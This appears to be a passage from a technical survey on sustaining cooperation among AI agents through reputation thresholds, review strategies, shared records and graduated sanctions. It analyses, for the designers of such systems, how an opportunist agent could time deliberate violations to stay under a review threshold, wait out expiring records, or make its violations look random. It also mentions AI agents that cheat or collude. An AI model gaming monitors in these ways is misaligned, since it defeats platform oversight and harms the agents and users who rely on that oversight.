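Let μ be the share of agents in good standing. An agent in good standing gets a mark in any given round with probability 1 − (1 − ε)μ. The probability that it survives long enough to get its next mark is

β = γ(1 − (1 − ε)μ) / (1 − γ(1 − ε)μ).

A newcomer eventually loses its good standing with probability βᴷ. When the population has settled into a steady state, this equals the share of agents in bad standing, so

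μ = 1 − βᴷ.

Two incentive conditions must also hold. An agent with a clean record must prefer to cooperate with a partner in good standing, so the future benefit of avoiding a first mark must be greater than g:

(1 − ε)(1 − μ)μ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ) > g.

An agent that is one mark away from exclusion must still be willing to defect against an excluded partner. If its standing is too valuable, it will cooperate with excluded agents to protect its own record, and exclusion will stop being a punishment. The future benefit of avoiding the last mark must therefore be less than l:

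γ(1 − ε)μ / (1 − γ(1 − ε)μ) < l.

The table applies these formulas to a case that Clark and colleagues simulated, in which lives last ten rounds on average (γ = 0.9), the error rate is 10%, g = 0.4 and l = 2.8.

| K | Agents in good standing | Benefit of avoiding the first mark (must exceed 0.4) | Benefit of avoiding the last mark (must be below 2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
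| 3 | 37% | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.43 | 2.69 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.14 | 3.89 |

Only K = 4 and K = 5 meet both conditions. At K = 3 or below, so many agents are in bad standing that a clean record brings few chances to cooperate, and newcomers gain by defecting. At K = 6, so few agents reach the threshold that a newcomer can defect with little risk. K = 5 is the better of the two workable values, producing cooperation in 0.90² ≈ 81% of meetings. At K = 5, slightly more than half of the marks against agents in good standing come from refusing excluded partners, and the rest come from errors.

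Clark and colleagues also tested whether agents with a different K could invade this population. They started with 95% of agents using K = 5 and gave the other 5% K = 1 and clean records. The number of new agents adopting each strategy was proportional to its size and average payoff. The K = 1 agents did well at first because they defected against many partners who were still cooperating with them. Their records soon deteriorated, their payoffs fell, and they died out. Invaders with K = 9 never earned more than the K = 5 agents on average, and they also died out.

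### The ceiling on cooperation

With very long lives and very rare errors, the conditions reduce to

g < μ < l/(1 + l).

The upper bound on μ comes from an agent one mark away from exclusion. Errors are so rare that it gets this last mark only when it meets an excluded partner, which happens with probability 1 − μ per round. Before that, it cooperates μ/(1 − μ) times on average. It could keep its standing by cooperating with the excluded partner, but it would lose l. To deter this, l must exceed μ/(1 − μ), which is equivalent to μ < l/(1 + l).

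A newcomer also loses μ/(1 − μ) rounds of cooperation for a mark, but only if it survives long enough to use up its whole allowance. The probability of that is 1 − μ, so the expected loss from a mark is μ, which must exceed g.

Cooperation therefore requires g < l/(1 + l). Clark and colleagues prove that if this condition holds, a suitable K can bring the share of agents in good standing as close as desired to l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, this ceiling is about 71%, and agents cooperate in about 51% of meetings. If the condition fails, GrimK sustains no cooperation in the limit. The condition fails whenever g is 1 or more, which includes the earlier examples with g = l = 1 and with g = 1, l = 0.5.

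Measuring violations as a percentage instead of a count doesn't raise the ceiling. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) extends the result to every rule that divides records into good and bad and makes bad standing permanent, including rules that exclude an agent the first time its violation rate exceeds a limit.

Away from the limit, the bound can be higher or lower. For g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the upper bound is above 71% for every combination of lifespan and noise that the researchers tabulated. With lives of 20 rounds and a 5% error rate, for example, the formulas give 79%. The best achievable share may be lower than these bounds because K must be a whole number.

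Frequent errors eventually make any threshold fail. The first incentive condition has a solution only if

ε < ((1 − g)/(1 + g))².

| Gain from defecting, g | Highest error rate at which GrimK can work |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% |

The limit doesn't depend on K or on how long agents live. When errors are frequent, an agent that tries to cooperate is likely to get a mark anyway, so it gains little by trying. If the cheating rates that Gray Swan measured were error rates in such a game, GrimK could sustain cooperation among agents like Claude Fable 5.2, at 4.1%, only if g were below about 0.66. At 44.1%, the highest rate among the models with downloadable weights, g would have to be below about 0.20. A platform with less reliable agents would have to reduce the gain from violating, because adjusting the threshold wouldn't solve the problem.

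### When the starting point decides the outcome

Even a well-chosen K can lead to different outcomes depending on agents' initial records. In the comparison of a strict and a lenient rule by Clark and colleagues, described earlier, K was 1 or 2, agents lived for five rounds on average (γ = 0.8), and ε was 0.02. With K = 1 there is one steady state, with about 25% of agents in good standing, while with K = 2 there are three, with 98.6%, 91.8% and 64.7% in good standing.

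If every agent starts with a clean record, the share of agents in good standing settles at 98.6%. If every agent starts in bad standing, the share recovers only to 64.7%, even with the same rule, error rate and agents. When many agents are in bad standing, those in good standing often have to refuse them, which adds marks to their own records and keeps the share low. The share rises to 98.6% if it is slightly above 91.8% and falls to 64.7% if it is slightly below.

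These states result if everyone follows the rule, but the incentive conditions may not hold in all of them. The 98.6% state is an equilibrium only if g is below about 0.41 and l is above about 3.4. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, only the 64.7% state is an equilibrium, because the threat of exclusion in the 98.6% state is too remote to deter newcomers.

The 71% ceiling has a related weakness. Suppose that g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, agents live for 100 rounds on average, and the error rate is 1%. With a threshold of K = 37, the equations have solutions at 58%, 71% and almost 100%. The threshold is so high because agents get nearly all their marks by refusing excluded partners. The 71% state satisfies both incentive conditions, but it is unstable. A small drop sends the population to 58%, which is also an equilibrium, while a small rise moves it toward 100%, where agents with clean records would gain by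 defecting.

In the limit of long lives and rare errors, every GrimK equilibrium with more than 1 − 1/e ≈ 63% of agents in good standing is a dividing line of this kind. A designer who needs the population to recover from disturbances should therefore expect less than the ceiling. A one-time amnesty that clears all records can move a population to its highest steady state, but the population will stay there only if agents in that state have an incentive to keep following the strategy.

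### Recording why an agent defected

The ceiling exists largely because agents have violations recorded against them for enforcing the norm. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, showed that a slightly richer record removes the ceiling. If the record of each meeting includes the partner's action as well as the agent's, observers can count defection against a cooperator as a violation and ignore mutual defection. Nearly full cooperation is then possible in any prisoner's dilemma if agents live long enough and errors are rare enough. Observers don't need to know the partner's history. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky compare the richer record with Airbnb, where users can look up the feedback that a person's past partners left and received, while eBay and Amazon show less context.

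Another solution is to let either agent leave a meeting, which gives both a lower payoff than mutual cooperation. An agent can then punish an excluded partner by leaving. Agents have little reason to leave a cooperative partner, so observers can safely ignore departures and count only defections. For AI agents, logs would have to distinguish declining a transaction from cheating in one.

Even without this extra context, agents can do better than GrimK by keeping several separate records and using them in rotation. With 100 records, an agent's behavior in round 250 depends only on what it and its partner did in rounds 150 and 50. If agents live for 1,000 rounds on average, each record covers about ten rounds. At an error rate of 0.1%, errors then affect roughly 1% of records, and each error makes the agent lose its standing in only one round out of 100. When g < l, this technique allows nearly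 full cooperation in the limit if g < 1 or l > g + g². For g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, it raises cooperation in the limit from 71% to almost 100%.

When g is 1 or more, this solution also requires agents close to exclusion to cooperate with everyone, including partners who will defect. These agents accept the loss l to protect their standing. This slows the rate at which agents are permanently excluded, so fewer agents have to punish anyone.

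All of these designs assume that agents can't edit their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies agents that can erase entries, and finds that this reverses the payoff condition in the prisoner's dilemma. When records show only an agent's own actions, no cooperation survives if l is at least as large as g for even one of the two sides. If g is larger than l for both sides, some cooperation is possible among agents with intermediate lifespans.

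### Punishing only when violations exceed chance

Excluding agents after a fixed number of violations penalizes long-lived ones, because even a careful agent eventually makes that many mistakes. The alternative is to compare an agent's violations with the number expected by chance. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed*, applied this idea to offenses such as leaving income off a tax return, where the authorities can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

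Suppose that an innocent person commits the offense by accident with probability α in each period. Under Rubinstein's policy, the authorities punish an offense only if the person's past offense rate is above α plus a margin:

margin after t periods = √(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t), with k > 1.

With α = 10% and k = 1.1, the authorities tolerate a rate of up to 15.5% after 100 periods, 12.0% after 1,000 and 10.7% after 10,000. The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a random average can deviate from its expected value. It ensures that an innocent person is almost surely punished only a finite number of times, and that someone who keeps offending deliberately can't improve their long-run average payoff.

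The margin has to shrink over time, but not too quickly. If it stays fixed at, say, 2 percentage points, a person can deliberately offend in an extra 1% of periods forever and almost never exceed the limit. With no margin, the authorities would punish an innocent person infinitely often. If they detect only some offenses, they should compare the recorded rate with α times the probability of detection.

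Rubinstein assumed that people care only about their average payoff over an infinite future, so a long delay before punishment doesn't matter. Radner's *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (1985) dropped this assumption. In Radner's model, an employer sees whether a worker succeeds or fails but not how hard the worker tried. The employer pays a good wage during a review phase of fixed length, then counts the successes. If there are enough, a new review phase begins; otherwise, a penalty phase of low pay and low effort comes first.

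Radner compares a review strategy to a quality-control chart in a factory. Longer review periods give better evidence about the worker's effort, but they also delay any penalty, which weakens deterrence if the worker is impatient. If the worker and the employer are both patient enough, a suitable review strategy can bring them arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome.

### An example with 20 interactions

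Suppose that a platform reviews each agent after every 20 interactions and excludes it if the record shows 5 or more violations. If violations occur independently at rate p, the probability of exclusion is

P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) pᵏ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 4.

The table compares this rule with three others.

| Exclude at | 10% violation rate | 20% | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
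| 3 or more in 20 | 32% | 79% | 91% | over 99% |
| 5 or more in 20 | 4% | 37% | 59% | 95% |
| 9 or more in 20 | under 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 40% |
| 33 or more in 100 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 4% | 94% |

Suppose ordinary agents err 10% of the time and serious violators break the norm 40% of the time. If the platform excludes any agent with 5 or more recorded violations in 20 interactions, it excludes 4% of ordinary agents and 95% of serious violators. If the ordinary error rate rises to 25%, perhaps because tasks become harder or the monitor less accurate, the same threshold excludes 59% of ordinary agents. Raising the threshold to 9 reduces this to 4%, but then only 40% of serious violators are excluded. The platform can recover most of its accuracy by reviewing 100 interactions at a time, although violators then stay much longer before their first review.

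A 4% risk of wrongful exclusion also accumulates. After ten reviews, the rule has excluded about 36% of agents that err 10% of the time. If exclusion is permanent, the rule must either tolerate a higher violation rate in shorter records or take the agent's whole history into account in later reviews. Radner's temporary penalty phases avoid the problem because a wrongly penalized agent eventually returns.

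### Agents that use up their allowance

These calculations treat an agent's violation rate as fixed, but an opportunist can adjust its behavior to the rule. In Radner's model, a worker who has already done well enough can "coast" to the end of the review phase.

Under the rule of 5 in 20, an opportunist can violate deliberately without raising its risk of exclusion. Suppose it errs 10% of the time when it tries to comply. It complies until the number of interactions left equals the number of violations it can still commit without being excluded, and then violates in all of them. For example, if it has one violation after 17 interactions, it can violate in the last three and finish with four. Its probability of exclusion is still 4%, the same as for an honest agent. But it has four violations whenever it passes a review, while an honest agent has two on average.

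The opposite problem arises if an agent reaches five violations early in a review. Further violations carry no extra penalty, so the agent can keep committing them until the review ends. A platform can prevent this by excluding the agent as soon as it records the fifth.

To prevent coasting, the platform can hide when reviews begin and end. An opportunist then can't tell which violations it can commit without being excluded. If it still averages four violations per 20 interactions but spreads them at random, its risk of exclusion rises from 4% to 37% per review. Adding one deliberate violation at a random point to an otherwise honest record raises the risk by about 7 percentage points. With g = 0.4, this deters the violation if the agent would lose more from exclusion than it gains from about six rounds of mutual cooperation.

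Ending each review at a random time has a similar effect. An agent that tracks its own violations can still space them out so that it rarely commits five within 20 interactions. But it can never be sure that a review is over, so a later mistake could still push it over the threshold.

Secrecy has limited value when agents are very patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compared systems where everyone sees the performance signals with systems where only a supervisor does. Private signals make more outcomes possible, so they can improve on public ones. But under a condition on how well the signals identify individual behavior, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate in both systems as agents become more patient (as the discount factor approaches 1).

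### When observers disagree about an agent's standing

A threshold is harder to apply if each agent keeps its own private records. Suppose A refuses to cooperate with B because A believes B is in bad standing. Observers who agree about B will see this as justified punishment, but those who think B is in good standing will see it as a violation by A. A single error about B thus creates a disagreement about A, which can spread further when others decide how to treat A.

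Earlier research identified eight rules for judging others, known as the leading eight, that sustain cooperation when everyone agrees on reputations. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations where agents observed only some interactions and sometimes misperceived them. Most of the eight rules were no longer stable. In most cases, they didn't spread at all, and even when one did, frequent errors could greatly reduce cooperation.

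The choice of rule matters because it affects which actions count as violations, as two well-known rules show. Under stern judging, an observer approves of agents that cooperate with partners in good standing or defect against partners in bad standing, and disapproves of everything else. Under simple standing, which is more lenient, the observer disapproves only of defecting against a partner in good standing, so cooperating with a partner in bad standing is acceptable.

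The table shows how both rules perform in a large population where everyone sees every action, but each judgment has the listed probability of being wrong. Everyone uses the same judgment when the record is shared, while observers with private records make errors independently.

| Rule and type of record | Cooperation at 1% errors | 5% | 10% | Cooperation with a permanent defector at 1% errors | 5% | 10% |
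|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, shared record | 99% | 95% | 90% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Simple standing, private records | 98% | 90% | 82% | 3% | 14% | 25% |
| Stern judging, private records | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Stern judging fails completely with private records, however small the error rate ε. On a scale where 1 is full agreement between observers and 0 is chance, each round of judgments multiplies their average agreement by (1 − 2ε)². Opinions eventually become no better than coin flips, so a permanent defector gets as much cooperation as anyone else. If everyone starts in good standing and the error rate is 5%, cooperation drops to about 57% after ten rounds.

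Under simple standing, everyone approves of cooperation, whatever they think of the partner, so each cooperative act brings opinions back together. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) finds that simple standing can be evolutionarily stable when agents judge each other privately, while stern judging cannot.

The rule's stability depends on payoffs. At a 5% error rate, an agent that always cooperates is in good standing with 95% of observers, compared with 90% for an agent that follows the rule. If cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, unconditional cooperators do better than rule-followers when b is more than about twice c. They can then spread and leave the population vulnerable to defectors.

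### Graded reputations and shared records

Basing each reputation on several actions can reduce disagreement. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Laura Schmid and colleagues replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with numerical scores. Agents cooperated with anyone whose score was above a threshold. The researchers found that scores correct errors, because one mistaken observation usually isn't enough to move an agent across the threshold. They also found that scores made four of the leading eight rules robust to private and unreliable information.

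Observers can disagree much less often about whether to condemn an agent if they look at more of its actions and tolerate a few violations. Suppose that two observers each see a different random sample of an agent's actions. If each sees one action and condemns the agent if it is a violation, they disagree 18% of the time about an agent with a 10% violation rate, and 48% of the time about one with a 40% rate. If each sees 20 actions and condemns the agent for 5 or more violations, they disagree 8% of the time about the first agent and 10% of the time about the second.

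Even a second observation helps avoid condemning honest agents by mistake. Penn Today describes research by Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues on a rule summarized as "look twice, forgive once", where an observer looks at two actions and approves if at least one was good. If each observation is wrong 10% of the time, an honest agent gets a bad reputation only 1% of the time, compared with 10% after a single look. However, a permanent defector passes 19% of the time. Michel-Mata was looking for a mechanism that worked without the public institutions that earlier theory had required to enforce agreement.

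A shared record is more effective where such an institution is available. In the table above, it raises cooperation under stern judging from 50% to 95% at a 5% error rate, without making any individual judgment more accurate. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) attributes the difference to how strongly observers' opinions are correlated, and proves that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent. A shared record makes opinions perfectly correlated. But one wrong entry then turns the whole population against an agent, and a false report can do much more damage.

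AI agents may not need a single central record to get some of this benefit. Clark and colleagues note that differing assessments would change their results little if each partner learned the other's assessment of it before acting. Software agents could exchange this information at the start of each interaction. An agent that knows its partner considers it excluded can expect defection and defect too, avoiding the loss l from cooperating alone.

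## Graduated sanctions: penalties that rise with repetition, harm or prevalence

Under a tolerance threshold, an agent faces no penalty until it reaches the limit, and then it is excluded. Communities that share fisheries, forests or irrigation water often impose several lesser penalties before excluding anyone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many such communities in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and identified eight principles behind the ones that lasted. One of them is graduated sanctions, in which a first offense usually brings a light penalty and heavier ones follow if the offender persists or the offense is serious.

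Ostrom's finding describes the rules that successful communities had, so it doesn't prove that graduated sanctions caused their success. Members of these communities could also recognize each other and expected to stay for a long time, but AI agents may do neither.

### What the penalty depends on

Researchers use the word "graduated" for penalties that depend on three different things.

| The penalty rises with | Example | What the enforcer must know |
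|---|---|---|
| The offender's history | An agent's third false product claim costs more than its first | Each agent's past violations |
| The size of the offense | Exceeding a catch limit by ten fish costs more than exceeding it by one | How far the act departed from the norm |
| The number of violators | The same violation costs more when half the group is violating | How many agents are violating now |

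Ostrom's principle refers to the seriousness and context of a violation, which could cover repetition, harm and prevalence. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) cites a finding by Cox that communities raise penalties with either the severity or the repetition of violations.

The basis for setting penalties determines which honest mistakes are treated leniently. Penalties based on an agent's history are lenient toward agents that rarely err, while those based on the size of the violation are lenient toward agents that err often but only slightly. If penalties depend on the number of violators, the same mistake can be punished differently depending on what other agents are doing.

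### A flat fine and a rising fine over ten rounds

Suppose an enforcer records every violation over 10 rounds. One agent violates the norm in 50% of rounds and another in 10%. With a flat fine of 1 per violation, the first agent pays 5 on average and the second pays 1.

Now suppose that the nth violation costs n − 1, so the first is free, the second costs 1 and the third costs 2. An agent with N violations pays

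0 + 1 + … + (N − 1) = N(N − 1)/2,

which is the number of pairs among its violations. Ten rounds contain 45 pairs, and an agent with violation rate p violates in both rounds of a pair with probability p². Its expected total is therefore 45p², or 11.25 for the first agent and 0.45 for the second. The agent that violates five times as often pays 25 times as much.

This advantage shrinks when ordinary agents violate often. If they do so in 30% of rounds, their total penalty averages 4.05, and the 50% violator's is only about 2.8 times as large. An enforcer can restore much of the contrast by starting the ladder later. The last column of the table shows a ladder on which the first four violations carry no penalty, the fifth carries a penalty of 1, the sixth a penalty of 2, and so on.

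| Violation rate | Flat fine of 1 | nth violation costs n − 1 | Ladder starts at the fifth violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| 30% | 3 | 4.05 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 5 | 11.25 | 2.17 |
| Ratio of 50% to 30% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 |

The later start protects ordinary agents but lets every opportunist commit four unpunished violations in ten rounds. As with a tolerance threshold, the right starting point depends on how often compliant agents make errors. If an enforcer copies a ladder from a population with few errors and uses it in one with many, it will fine ordinary agents heavily. At a 30% violation rate, an agent pays more under the ladder that starts at the second violation than under the flat fine.

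### Why old violations must expire

If violations never expire, even a careful agent eventually faces severe penalties. After t rounds, an agent with violation rate p has about pt violations on its record, so the penalty for its next one is about pt, and its expected penalty in that round is about p²t. For an agent that errs 10% of the time, the expected penalty reaches 1 after 100 rounds, which equals the payoff from mutual cooperation. After 1,000 rounds, the penalty for a single mistake is about 100. An agent with a 1% error rate reaches an expected penalty of 1 after 10,000 rounds, which software agents may complete quickly.

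If the penalty for each violation instead equals the number of violations in the previous W rounds, the expected penalty settles at Wp² per round. The frequent violator's expected penalty is still 25 times the careful agent's, but neither grows forever. With W = 10, an agent that errs 10% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.1 per round, the same as under a flat fine of 1. The graduated penalty is lower than the flat fine for agents that err less often than this and higher for those that err more often.

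Expiry also gives opportunists a way to avoid penalties. Suppose an opportunist never errs, gains 1 from each violation, and risks only the fine. It can violate once, wait until its record is clean, and violate again without a fine. A longer window makes this less frequent but penalizes honest agents more.

| Rounds before a violation expires | Penalty per round at 10% errors | At 30% errors | How often the opportunist can violate for free |
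|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Once every 6 rounds |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Once every 11 rounds |
| 50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | Once every 51 rounds |

When violations are more profitable, an opportunist may do better to commit several in a row. With a gain of 4 per violation and a ten-round window, it can violate four times, incur penalties of 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for a total gain of 16, and then wait ten rounds. To deter this, the enforcer needs penalties that rise faster or a longer window, but graduated penalties only limit opportunism as long as the first ones are smaller than the gain from violating.

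Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, describes a similar system of rising penalties for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1. Each defection carries a penalty of λk, where k is the player's count of past defections and λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds 1, cooperating is better in every round, whatever the other player does. With λ = 0.4, the penalties for the first three defections are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so a player that considers only the current round defects three times before it stops. Harré argues that forward-looking agents, particularly AI systems, would avoid building up penalties. But the opportunist described above also looks ahead, and it still uses every penalty-free violation.

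Harré suggests letting the violation count decay exponentially so that agents aren't punished forever for occasional lapses. If the count shrinks by 10% each round, an agent with violation rate p has an average count of about 9p, so its average penalty is similar to what it would be under a nine-round window. The record never becomes completely clean, so an opportunist gains less by waiting.

Records can also fade so that waiting alone doesn't improve an agent's reputation, but later good behavior improves it faster. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. An agent's reputation is α/(α + β), where α counts good outcomes and β counts bad ones. Both shrink by about 1% per round, so they halve in roughly 69 rounds. If an agent with α = 2 and β = 8 is inactive for that long, it ends up with α = 1 and β = 4, and its reputation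 is still 0.2. Five good outcomes would then raise its reputation to 0.6, compared with 0.47 without the decay.

### Fines that match the size of the offense

Iwasa and Lee (2013), in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, found that fines that grow with the offense can maximize the total payoff of everyone involved. Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, point out that this result comes from a static model in which punishing costs nothing.

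An example shows why differences between agents can favor such fines. Suppose that each fish caught above a limit lowers the rest of the group's payoff by 2. One crew values an extra fish at 1, and another values it at 3. A fine of 2 per fish stops the first crew, while the second keeps fishing and pays the fine. Each extra fish the second crew catches raises the total payoff by 1, because it is worth 3 to the crew and does 2 in harm.

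A flat fine of 10 for any excess works less well. The second crew gains by exceeding the limit if it can catch at least four extra fish, and the first crew gains if it can catch at least 11. Once a crew has decided to pay the fine, it has no reason to stop at a small excess.

Measurement errors strengthen the case for a fine per fish. If the monitor overcounts by one fish in 10% of cases, a crew that catches exactly the limit pays 0.2 on average under the fine per fish and 1 under the flat fine.

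The second crew keeps violating the norm in this example. That is acceptable if the goal is to maximize total payoff and the fine covers the harm. It is less acceptable for a norm such as a ban on deceptive product claims, because a seller shouldn't be allowed to deceive people just by paying a fine. Visible violations can also spread, as they did among the coding agents in Vaid's experiment, and a fine that covers only the direct harm would then be too small.

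### Strict punishment in fixed neighborhoods

Shimao and Nakamaru simulated how punishment and cooperation evolve together. In their simulation, 2,500 individuals played public goods games in groups of four, each contributing between 0 and 1. Each individual had a tolerance level and could give up some of its payoff to punish group members who contributed too little. A punished member lost ten times what the punisher gave up.

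A strictness parameter determined how sharply the penalty fell as contributions rose. At high values, individuals who contributed less than the tolerance level received nearly the full penalty, and those who contributed more received almost none. At lower values, the penalty declined gradually. Individuals with low scores were more likely to die, and the offspring of others replaced them. Shimao and Nakamaru note that this process can also represent social learning, in which individuals with poor results drop their strategy and copy someone else's.

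The study compared a square lattice, where everyone interacted with the same neighbors, with a population where partners were chosen at random. Without punishment, average contributions after a million generations were only 0.06 on the lattice and 0.04 with random partners. Punishment raised contributions in both settings, except that penalties that hardly depended on contributions failed in both. Graduated punishment worked better than strict punishment with random partners, but worse on the lattice.

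On the lattice, a strict punisher keeps meeting the same neighbors, who avoid the penalty only by raising their contributions above its tolerance level. With random partners, a strict punisher often gives up payoff to punish someone at full strength whom it won't meet again. A graduated punisher gives up less to punish partners who contribute fairly well. Partners also benefit from contributing a little more, even if they don't know how much the next punisher will demand.

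The advantage of strict punishment may not apply to AI agents that work in fixed teams. Punishment spreads on the lattice partly because it kills neighbors and makes room for the punisher's offspring. This assumption also produces the odd result that cooperation evolves less when contributions are more productive, because cooperators then help their rivals survive. Agents in the simulation also never contribute too little by accident. In a team with frequent errors, strict punishment would regularly penalize members that meant to comply.

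### Fines that rise with the number of violators

Couto and colleagues studied a dilemma in which groups try to avert a disaster. In the main simulations, a population of 100 forms groups of four at random, and each member starts with 1 unit. Contributing costs 0.1. If fewer than three members contribute, everyone loses whatever they have left with probability r. Some contributors also pay a tax of 0.03 to support an institution that fines each non-contributor 0.3. One taxpayer per group is enough to fund it. Members tend to copy strategies that earn more, and sometimes switch at random.

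Under the strict policy, the fine and the tax are fixed. Under a graduated policy, the fine depends on the number of defectors j in the group:

fine = constant × 1/(1 + exp(−η(j − (N − M)))).

Here N is the group size, M is the number of contributors needed, and η controls how steeply the fine rises. This logistic curve reaches half its maximum when j equals N − M, the largest number of defectors that still leaves enough contributors. With N = 4, M = 3 and η = 2.5, a lone defector pays 50% of the maximum. Two defectors pay 92% each, and three pay 99% each. The tax can follow the same curve, in which case taxpayers owe only 8% of the maximum when nobody defects.

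When the risk of disaster was low, grading both the fine and the tax more than tripled the share of groups that succeeded, compared with the strict policy. Grading only the fine produced more cooperators but had little effect on how many members paid for enforcement. When the tax was graded too, taxpayers could coexist with other cooperators because the tax nearly disappeared once defection became rare.

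Couto and colleagues describe graduated punishment as less severe than strict punishment, but it is less severe only for a lone defector, who pays about 0.2 instead of 0.3. When two or more defect, each pays more than 0.3, because they scaled the curve so that the fine averaged over different numbers of defectors equals the strict fine. Part of the improvement may therefore come from heavier fines in groups where cooperation has already broken down. The model also assumes that the institution can fine every defector, which an enforcer with limited capacity could not do during a wave of violations.

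Fines of this kind are harder to justify when violations are mostly mistakes. An agent that errs can expect to pay 62% of the maximum fine if the other three members each err 10% of the time, and 79% if they each err 30% of the time. The penalty for a mistake therefore rises as mistakes become more common, even though each one is then weaker evidence of the agent's intentions. A designer who uses this policy should first check whether an increase in violations comes from opportunism, a harder task or a faulty monitor.

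### Why the models disagree

Iwasa and Lee favored graduated fines, while Shimao and Nakamaru found strict punishment more effective in a network, but only when neighbors were fixed. That condition narrows what Couto and colleagues call a seeming contradiction between the two results. Couto's groups form at random, and both models favor graduated punishment in that setting.

The studies also define success differently. Iwasa and Lee looked for the highest total payoff, which can occur with some profitable violations. Shimao and Nakamaru measured how much individuals contributed after a long period of evolution, and Couto and colleagues measured how often groups reached a target. A steep penalty at the target makes sense when falling just short is as bad as contributing nothing, but not when every unit contributed helps.

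Penalties can also vary because some punishers invest more than others, rather than because offenses differ. *A double-edged sword* finds, in a model of crime, that uniform punishment generally leaves fewer criminals than varied punishment. Varied punishment did better only when crime was not very tempting and light punishers could thrive. We therefore shouldn't expect a group of AI agents that each choose their own penalties to get the benefits of a shared scale of graduated penalties.

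These models support graduated sanctions in a marketplace where agents meet many different partners. The evidence for fixed teams is weaker because the lattice result depends on unusual evolutionary assumptions and does not account for mistakes.

### A laboratory test

None of these three models raises the penalty for repeat offenders. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) tested this kind of escalation, a version of Ostrom's principle, in a laboratory experiment. Participants could sanction each other in a common-pool resource game, in which each person gains by taking more from a shared stock but everyone loses if the group takes too much. The experiment compared strict sanctions with sanctions that depended on the offender's history, and rules that participants chose with rules that the researchers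 imposed.

Graduated sanctions were more effective than strict ones in the long term. There was only partial evidence that chosen rules worked better than imposed ones.

A delayed benefit is consistent with how graduated fines add up. If the fine for the nth violation is n − 1, an offender's total is lower than under a flat fine of 1 for the first two violations, equal at the third, and higher from the fourth onward. Short trials may therefore underestimate the benefit of graduated sanctions, because few participants reach the higher fines.

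Human participants remember their earlier penalties and may care whether a rule seems fair, so the result may not apply to AI agents. Zosh and colleagues simulated learning agents that managed a shared resource and voted for representatives who set policy. The agents managed the resource fairly well, but graduated sanctions did not emerge. Designers who want AI agents to use graduated sanctions may have to build them in.

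### Escalating and reversible penalties for AI agents

Ye and Steinhardt used removal as the only penalty in their simulations. They suggest that future work could try temporary suspension or throttling, which limits how often an agent can act or how visible its actions are.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes a range of penalties for agents that collude. A platform could lower an agent's score, take away tools or communication channels, or restrict its access to other agents. An agent facing access restrictions would first lose access to valuable transactions, then be removed for a fixed period, and finally be banned permanently. Penalties would rise after repeated violations or when the evidence is stronger. Adjusting for evidence is useful in a noisy population, since a platform can respond to a doubtful report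 with a restriction that it can easily reverse.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) bases its proposal on an episode in which a hunting band sanctioned an accomplished hunter named Cephu. Even the lowest-status members could take part, and the sanction ended when Cephu rejoined the band. Under the proposal, AI agents would restrict their dealings with a violator in proportion to a verified breach and restore them after the violator had remedied it. Because restoration would depend on repairing the harm, an opportunist could not simply wait for its record to expire. Governance graphs, covered in a later section, encode such steps as explicit rules.

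In Johnson's system, an agent's penalty depends on its violations over the last 50 rounds and how severe they were. Penalties rise from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and eventually bans. Serious violations, such as abusing the system, count for more than bad content.

Agents that seem to be malfunctioning enter quarantine instead of moving up the ladder of sanctions. Until someone repairs them, their votes carry less weight and their contributions wait in a low-priority queue. The system treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of bad intent. An opportunist could try to make its violations look random, but an agent that is still failing when its quarantine expires moves to the ordinary ladder.

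Johnson's simulations don't show whether this ladder works, because no agent collected enough violations to reach even the first step. Each of the 60 runs had 100 agents, 10% or 20% of them malicious, and lasted 500 rounds. Johnson suggests that the reputation system may have limited the damage first, or that the thresholds were too lenient. The paper also reports that 3.3% of honest and malfunctioning agents received serious sanctions in the milder scenario. But the figure is the same with sanctions switched off, so it can't measure how often the ladder punished agents wrongly.

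### Agents that don't remember being punished

A warning normally works because the offender remembers it. Many AI agents keep no memory between tasks, so an agent warned in one round may have no record of it in the next. Johnson therefore distinguishes deterrence, which changes what an agent chooses to do, from containment, which limits the harm it can do.

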